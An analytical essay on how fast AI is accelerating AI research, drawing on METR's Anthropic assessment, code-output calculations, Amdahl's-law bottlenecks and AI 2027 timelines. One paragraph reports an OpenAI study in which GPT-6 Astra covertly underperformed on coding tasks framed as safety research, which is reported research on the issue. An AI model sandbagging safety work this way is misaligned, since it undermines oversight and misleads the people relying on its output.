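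Random assignment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so this measures the gain from a better model rather than the gain from using AI at all. It also excludes any time participants spent waiting for the script to run.

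### Review and judgement

Anthropic cites Amdahl's law as a reason to expect a smaller speedup overall than on individual tasks, and says that human code review has already become a new bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend 10% of the week reviewing code would need 80% of it to review eight times as much with the same care.

Companies could loosen this limit by reviewing less carefully or by handing the review to AI. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so it is useful as a second check but would have missed most of them.

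Choosing what to do next is another slow step. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next move. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic also says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

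### From code to research output

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code would represent. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI speeds up none of their other work.

With a Cobb-Douglas function, the middle case between substitutes and complements, the calculation is short. If coding took up a share β of the time and code output grows by a factor *M*, then

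researcher uplift = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It is much smaller than 8 because the researcher still has to think, write and talk to people at the old speed.

Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, which counts against the idea that coding and other research work are strict complements, meaning that every unit of research needs a fixed amount of each. If they were, instant coding would free half of a researcher's time. The researcher could then do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. Strict complementarity could still hold only if at least three quarters of the code added nothing to the research.

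A softer limit could still exist. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would make a researcher at most four times as productive. Kwa's argument also concerns how researchers divide their own time, so it isn't evidence of how well their work substitutes for compute.

The estimate of 2.8 hardly depends on the elasticity. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. AI must then have made each hour of coding far more productive to explain an eightfold rise in code output, and that frees a lot of time for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same rise. The two effects almost cancel when output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here.

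They no longer cancel out at the latest figure. In its October securities filing, Anthropic put third-quarter code contributed per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The last column of the table applies Kwa's formulas to 45.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding implied by 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift at 8 times the code | Researcher uplift at 45 times the code |
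|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

In June, the volume of code gave a fairly precise estimate of the uplift, assuming the code was as useful as before. By October, the same method gave a range of about 4-fold to 12-fold. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would narrow this range, because each elasticity implies a different share of time spent coding.

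### Verbose and low-value code

Kwa's main worry is that AI may use more lines of code for the same job, so that a line in 2026 accomplishes less than a line in 2024. In METR's experiment with open-source developers in early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by a factor of 1.83, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls from 2.8 to about 2.1.

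Verbosity probably can't explain the whole rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem to Kwa much wordier than the ones before them.

AI also helps most with low-stakes code. Kwa separates this from high-stakes code and assumes that AI speeds up the high-stakes work much less, which gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Correcting for verbosity as well lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

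Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand, such as a tool for visualising how a project's tasks depend on one another. People may also write more code because coding has become fun. In the 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI explains part of that error, but Kwa doubts that this explanation applies at Anthropic.

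Other considerations raise the estimate. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for mid-2026.

Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that even less of the gain in coding carries through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). In Kwa's formula, getting 1.3 times the releases from up to 2.8 times the coding corresponds to a β of about a quarter instead of a half. Eight times the code would then mean only 1.7 times the research.

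Software releases differ from research results, though, and an AI company's internal code doesn't need customers. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the loss may be smaller for other groups. Still, β = 0.5 is a guess based on what people told Kwa seemed reasonable, and the study is a reason to take lower values seriously.

### From research output to R&D speedup

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. With no extra compute, raising 2.83 to the power 0.55 gives an R&D speedup of about 1.8, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.7.

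This explains how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was far from doubling the company's overall pace of progress, while its staff estimated that they were getting four times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace would require a researcher uplift of 3.5.

Kwa doesn't find the smaller number reassuring, because research compute has also been growing and Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't count that growth. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, even though AI's contribution would only just have reached the threshold.

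### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess how fast the company was progressing. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers can be graded.

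Much of the published case for acceleration inside AI companies relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
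| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

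The doubling may also reflect unusually slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. According to METR, the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The newer internal models fit that explanation badly because they kept improving at the faster pace. The result surprised some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

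Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said the details could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. Its team was not unanimous about the doubling. One member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

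The company's estimates had been close to METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

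### How much of it was AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration it saw in October. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That matches the figure from Kwa's calculation, but mostly by coincidence. Kwa used code from the second quarter, and METR looked at October. Greenblatt's formula also estimates software progress, whereas METR estimated the growth of capabilities, which comes partly from training larger models.

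Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this extra step explicit and works backwards through the chain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. For capabilities to grow twice as fast while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 times as fast if it normally supplies two thirds of the growth, or about 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it.

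If labour and experiment compute matter equally for improving software, the labour uplift must equal the square of the software speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Ideas also get harder to find, so the uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed is perhaps 10-fold, but stresses that much more or much less is plausible.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The match only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because small changes in the assumptions change the required uplift several-fold and staff have misjudged such things before.

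The table works forward through the chain to show how much of a gain is lost at each step. It uses Greenblatt's weights and assumes that coding took half of researchers' time, as Kwa does, and that software supplies half of the growth in capabilities.

| Quantity | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | 45 |
| Researcher output | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.8 | 2.8 |
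| Pace of capabilities progress | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The last entry is close to METR's estimate, but the agreement means little because varying the elasticity between 0.5 and 2 and software's share between a half and two thirds gives results from 1.5 to 3. None of the figures account for verbose code, AI's help with other work, or ideas getting harder to find. The general pattern is more trustworthy than any single entry, since a 45-fold rise in code and a doubling of progress can both be correct.

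### Does compute deserve some of the credit?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The dispute over a software intelligence explosion centres on experiment compute, and METR expected no significant shortage of it over the next 12 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) takes this assessment to mean that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration in that time. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

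A company that avoids a compute shortage by buying more compute still needs that compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. Some of the speedup that METR credits to AI would then come from the extra chips. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speedup below 50%.

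The calculation again uses Greenblatt's weights, under which labour gets 55% of the credit and compute 45% if both grow by the same factor. Splitting METR's 80% in those proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for everything else. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists remarks by Anthropic staff that fit the argument. One researcher said they were now short only of ideas and compute, not code.

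Tadepalli infers what Anthropic should have done with its compute, without data on what it did. The argument also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Tadepalli admits this is probably false, because Anthropic would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have had less reason to add compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold with every doubling.

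Part of the disagreement is over how much of the speedup to credit to AI. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company doubles its research compute in response, so that research goes twice as fast. AI alone would have sped up research by a factor of 1.46, and the extra compute alone by a factor of 1.37. If the company would not have bought the extra compute without AI, it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole doubling, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so.

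The relevant figure for forecasting progress on fixed hardware is 1.46. The objection also weakens Cotra's estimate of a 10-fold uplift. If compute grew in step with labour, a threefold labour uplift could be enough to make software progress three times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Figures for how much research compute Anthropic used each quarter would largely settle the question.

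### Work that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks how much research AI leads, not just how much AI speeds people up. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

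If Claude's 26% share of the work took no time and people did the other 74% as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The larger gains in the staff polls must therefore come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead. In February, Claude was leading almost nothing, yet in March staff estimated a 4-fold uplift. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

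### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment in the organisation.

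A company can therefore use AI heavily for coding without speeding up its progress, as one would expect if coding was not what limited that progress. Google DeepMind may also use AI less effectively than Anthropic does, or its earlier pace may have been harder to beat. The finding makes it risky to treat Anthropic's doubling as typical of the industry.

The company's position may already have shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark doesn't necessarily conflict with the October report, because a change in a trend takes several models to show up in an index, and a recent gain might not have been visible yet.

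OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks framed as either capabilities research or safety research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap. If the same difference appears in everyday work, AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, and a single company-wide speedup figure would not show this.

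## From limits on steps to a forecast of overall speedup

Knowing that one step is slow doesn't tell a forecaster how much faster the whole process can get. To put a number on that, the forecaster has to accept four premises:

1. The list of steps is complete.
2. AI does not speed up some of those steps.
3. Nobody can reach the goal without them.
4. The forecaster knows what share of the original time they take.

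If all four premises are true and the steps run one after another, the overall speedup has a known ceiling. The calculated ceiling is too high if the list leaves out a step that AI can't shorten. If AI turns out to speed up a supposedly fixed step, or somebody reaches the goal without that step, the ceiling is too low.

The second and third premises are enough to show that the overall speedup has a ceiling. But so does the speedup of almost any activity in the physical world, and a forecast requires a value for that ceiling.

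### Small shares, large errors

Errors in the fixed share matter most when the share is small, and at around 1% they can dominate the forecast.

| Forecaster's fixed share | Ceiling | Ceiling if the true share is one percentage point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.96 |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 |

One percentage point of a 250-day working year is two and a half days. A forecast of a 100-fold speedup relies on knowing to within that margin how long staff spend waiting each year, and few organisations have measured it that precisely.

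Averaging the possibilities doesn't help much, because it hides how widely the speedup ceilings differ. Suppose a forecaster thinks the fixed share is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4.5%. The ceiling is 200 in the first case and 22 in the second, a ninefold range, while the average share of 2.5% gives a single ceiling of 40.

The share of time spent waiting can also change if AI reorganises the work. A 100-day project with 5 days of waiting can be sped up by a factor of at most 20. If an AI team finds a plan that needs only 2 of those days, the ceiling rises to 50. If it instead runs more tests, one after another, and waits 10 days, the ceiling falls to 10. These changes of 3 and 5 days would look minor in the original schedule.

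### The speedups in AI 2027

The best-known dispute over these premises concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The accompanying forecast defines a series of milestones and estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one to the next without AI's help. It then divides those times by the predicted speedup from AI. The third column below gives the largest fixed share that would allow each speedup.

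| Milestone | Assumed speedup | Largest fixed share that allows it | That share of a year | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 73 days | 3.4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 15 days | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 35 hours | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 4 hours | |

Steve Newman, who expects much slower progress, objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. The forecast concentrates on designing, running and analysing experiments. Newman pointed out that AI companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and will probably have to take on new kinds of work as models get more complex. This is an unusual objection to the first premise because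 adding these tasks would reduce the forecast speedup.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could instead support a large speedup, because human research might be slowed by one thing that people are especially bad at and AI might be very good at. Newman replied with an example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little or no help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190.

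The commenter offered a different example, in which 199 activities take people a year each and one takes 100 years. An AI that was half as good as people at the 199, taking two years on each, but 100 times better at the slow one would finish everything in two years, but only if all 200 ran in parallel. If they ran one after another, people would need 299 years and the AI 399. Newman asked which activity in AI research was supposed to be the slow one, which the example doesn't specify.

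### What counts as a fixed step

Another reply was more damaging to Newman's argument. An activity belongs in the fixed share only if AI doesn't shorten it at all, and AI can shorten a task without being better at it than people. The forecast's superhuman AI researcher runs 30 times as fast as a person. If it were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, it would still finish them 30 times sooner, which raises the cap from 100 to 3,000. (With everything else 2,000 times faster, the overall speedup would be about 1,200.)

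Newman countered that a large number of very fast AI researchers might be worth little if they choose poor experiments, and that people would still have to do the choosing. But the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the job of the best human researcher, so an AI that can't choose experiments well hasn't reached that milestone. An activity that is hard to automate therefore delays the milestone but doesn't limit the speedup after it.

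Newman largely accepted this, and wrote that the objection from Amdahl's law had come mainly from misreading the milestones, but still believed that 3.4 years is far too short for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. So the same bottleneck can appear in a forecast either as a lower speedup or as a longer time to reach a milestone, and a forecast should count it exactly once.

Physical waits remain, though, however "researcher" is defined. The commenter who defended the milestones agreed that limits on compute could be very important. Another commenter listed work that has to be done in the data centre, such as replacing failed chips and cables, and said problems of this kind had stretched the training of GPT-4.5 from a planned month or two to over a year.

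The forecast had already answered a simpler version of the objection. Suppose that running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would need fewer of them. Newman thought that AI would develop this sort of judgement late. The evidence since then somewhat supports the forecast. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cited preliminary results suggesting that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions. However, the test used tasks with checkable answers, which the hardest choices in research rarely have.

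### How much a ceiling would delay the scenario

It is possible to work out roughly what a fixed share would do to the forecast. If people would need *H* years for a stage, AI makes most of the work *s* times faster, and a share *f* stays fixed, the stage takes

*H* × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

years. The table adds up the three stages from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The lower figure in each row applies the speedup that AI reaches by the end of each stage, and the higher figure applies the one it has at the start.

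| Fixed share throughout | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 3 to 22 months |
| 1% | 1.4 to 3.0 years |
| 5% | 6.1 to 7.6 years |
| 20% | 24 to 25 years |

Newman's 1% would cut the final speedup from 2,000 to less than 100, but it would delay superintelligence by only about 14 months, which is 1% of the roughly 117 years the work would take humans alone. A share of 5% would add about six years, and 20% would add about 23, so the change would no longer be sudden. Nobody has measured the share accurately enough to choose between these rows.

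The human-only times are even less certain than the speedups. The last stage accounts for 95 of the 117 years, and Newman found the argument for that figure hard to follow. One of the forecasters explained it as a series of guesses about how the last jump compares with the one before. If that stage would really take 30 years, a 5% share would produce a delay of about two and a half years instead of nearly six.

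### The forecast since April 2025

The authors have since moved their forecast both earlier and later. When the scenario came out, they considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant reason was that the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

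Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. These averages include benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. AI's contribution to the speed of research, the part of the scenario that Amdahl's law applies to, was furthest behind schedule. According to the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated it at only 17% of what they had predicted.

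*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

The August update made the model's later stages slower. Until then, the model had left out the time it takes to train a new AI system with better algorithms, so its list of steps was incomplete. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, concluded that there might be other omissions, and gave each simulation a 25% chance of taking at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. This is a reasonable way to handle the first premise because it allows for delays from steps that nobody has thought of yet, although the 25% and the six months are guesses.

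The latest and most dramatic revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Under the most aggressive of their August forecasts, this had less than a 4% chance. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

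Several of the new estimates extend a trend. If the ability to choose good experiments keeps improving at its recent pace, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid to late 2027. If the help that staff report getting from AI keeps growing exponentially, the date is mid-2028. Extending a trend doesn't require a list of steps, because the trend already reflects every bottleneck that has slowed progress so far. But it can't account for a bottleneck that starts to matter only once AI does most of the work, which is when, by Amdahl's law, the steps AI can't speed up limit the overall speedup most.

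When the modelers adjusted their full model to match the 1.7-fold speedup, it gave a median of February 2027. They had not worked out why the original model was so far off, so it is hard to know whether the adjusted version corrects the mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. An earlier, simpler model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It predicted more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, but that prediction was made nine months before the findings on Anthropic.

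### Years of progress in one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden forecast how much AI progress would happen in a year once AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year's worth is the progress made in a year at recent rates, counting gains from both better software and more compute.

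Davidson and Houlden start from a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but under their formula, research goes only about 15 times as fast. Progress depends on the square root of research labour, because compute for experiments matters equally and stays constant. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore makes progress about 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden also considered surveys and other estimates, and settled on a speedup between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

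After this jump, the pace can rise or fall. Each doubling of software takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *r* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find and *p* measures how much faster research goes with more AI researchers. At the median values, *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

The first jump accounts for most of the result. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplies half of all progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. If the pace never changed after the first jump, their range for that jump would give a 60% chance of software improving more than 6 times as fast as before, and a 17% chance of more than 20 times. These nearly match the headline figures, because the feedback loop speeds progress up in some simulations and slows it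 down in others, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

### How that forecast treats bottlenecks

Davidson and Houlden allow for limited compute, but their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. If thinking and experiments substitute less well for each other, the pace of software progress would have a limit. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, that limit would be about 5.7 times today's pace. Three years of progress in one year, to which they give a 60% chance, requires a pace of 6, so it would be just out of reach. At ρ = −0.2 the limit would be 32, and even ten years of progress in one would be possible.

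One version of the model accounts for training time more directly. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training runs have to take half as long, and the company uses up one doubling of software to shorten them. This hardly changes the results, partly because at a gentle acceleration the pace doubles only about once for every five doublings of software, so little extra software progress is needed.

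Davidson and Houlden assume no human delays, so the company never pauses to understand what its AI has done, check that it is safe or take legal advice. Suppose instead that all other work stopped for a week after each doubling of software while people ran checks. They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so three years of total progress corresponds to 24 doublings and ten years to 80. The checks would add 24 weeks to the time needed for three years of progress. For ten years of progress, the checks alone would take 80 weeks, so that much progress could not fit into one year. A company could choose to skip the checks, so this delay is not a physical limit.

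The forecast also depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden guess a factor of between a million and ten million billion. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) reports that James Tillman, a colleague of Davidson's, doubts one of the estimates behind this range. That estimate implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman and Davidson also discuss methods that help only in very large models, which AI researchers running small experiments might miss. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

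### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

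Patel's view changed mostly because of mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics had pointed out that AI still shows little sign of asking deep new questions, but Patel replies that it solved the problem anyway. A step that many people thought essential to that goal turned out to be unnecessary, so the third premise failed in this case. Patel expects the same in AI research, because companies care whether a method works and not whether anyone understands why.

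The comparison is good evidence that the thinking in AI research can speed up a great deal, but much weaker evidence about the time spent waiting for experiments, because a computer can check a proof without training a model. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI will soon be superhuman at the engineering behind large experiments. He thinks this will make experiments easier, but won't make the resulting models very different in kind.

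Erdil is more sceptical about a feedback loop that runs on a fixed amount of compute and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Those probabilities are closer together than the dates suggest, and both men said they didn't consider the gap huge. Erdil argues that the evidence isn't strong enough to expect the loop to keep going through many rounds of improvement, though he doesn't claim to know of a ceiling that rules out an explosion. His argument is a sensible reading of the second and fourth premises, since nobody has yet shown how far extra thinking can replace experiments. But uncertainty about the ceiling is also a reason not to be confident that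 progress will stay slow.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Expert forecasts about AI and biological weapons mostly concern how likely an outcome is, not how long it takes to reach. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, for example, estimated novices' success rates and the risk of an outbreak.

A forecaster can't turn such a probability into a speedup. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the chance of a deliberate outbreak from 1% to 3% a year. The chance of at least one in a decade then rises from about 10% to 26%. More people might be trying, more of them might succeed, or each might finish sooner and try again. All three could produce the same forecast, but only the last involves a speedup. The annual risk could therefore triple even if AI can't make any one project more than 1.5 times faster.

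The reverse inference fails too. In SaferAI's model, a shorter project raises the risk only if it leads to more attempts.

### Does faster AI research carry over?

Faster AI research brings better models sooner, which could then help with cyber intrusion and biological work. How much they help depends on how much waiting remains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that with today's models an intrusion takes 30 days of work and 2 of waiting, while a biological project takes 30 days of work and 40 of waiting. If a new model does the work five times faster, the intrusion takes 8 days instead of 32, which is four times as fast, and the biological project takes 46 instead of 70, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. Tripling the pace of AI research could bring that model in one year instead of three, but it would not shorten the biological project's 40 days of waiting.

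Some forecasters doubt that the models would improve equally in every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings about Anthropic concern progress towards automating AI research. They are not evidence that such AI would quickly match experts in other fields, which might require data from outside AI research. This is a fair criticism of the November revision to the *AI 2027* forecast, which uses METR's findings to predict both kinds of progress.

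Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that better ways of learning tend to be useful everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later worked for images too. Patel also cites a study he commissioned of training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can filter data and generate synthetic text without expertise in other fields.

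That reply is stronger for cyber intrusion than for biology. AI can practise on software inside a data centre and find out within seconds whether an attempt worked. Filtering can improve the records of past biological experiments, but it can't supply the result of one nobody has run. Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same limit in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* for products that developers have to test in the real world, such as self-driving cars. A 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower.

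In cyber intrusion, better models would not remove the time needed to copy large amounts of data or the wait for people at the target to act. Nor would they by themselves make software customers install fixes faster. If attackers get better models sooner while organisations take as long as before to update their systems, the same delay in updating does more harm.

In biology, they would not change how long cells take to grow, the need for equipment and materials, or the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. They could reduce failed attempts by giving better advice, but faster AI research makes that effect harder to measure. If a laboratory trial takes a year from choosing the models to publishing the results, its findings are normally one year of AI progress out of date. If AI research moved twice as fast, the findings would be out of date by what is now two years of progress, because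 the trial would still take a year.
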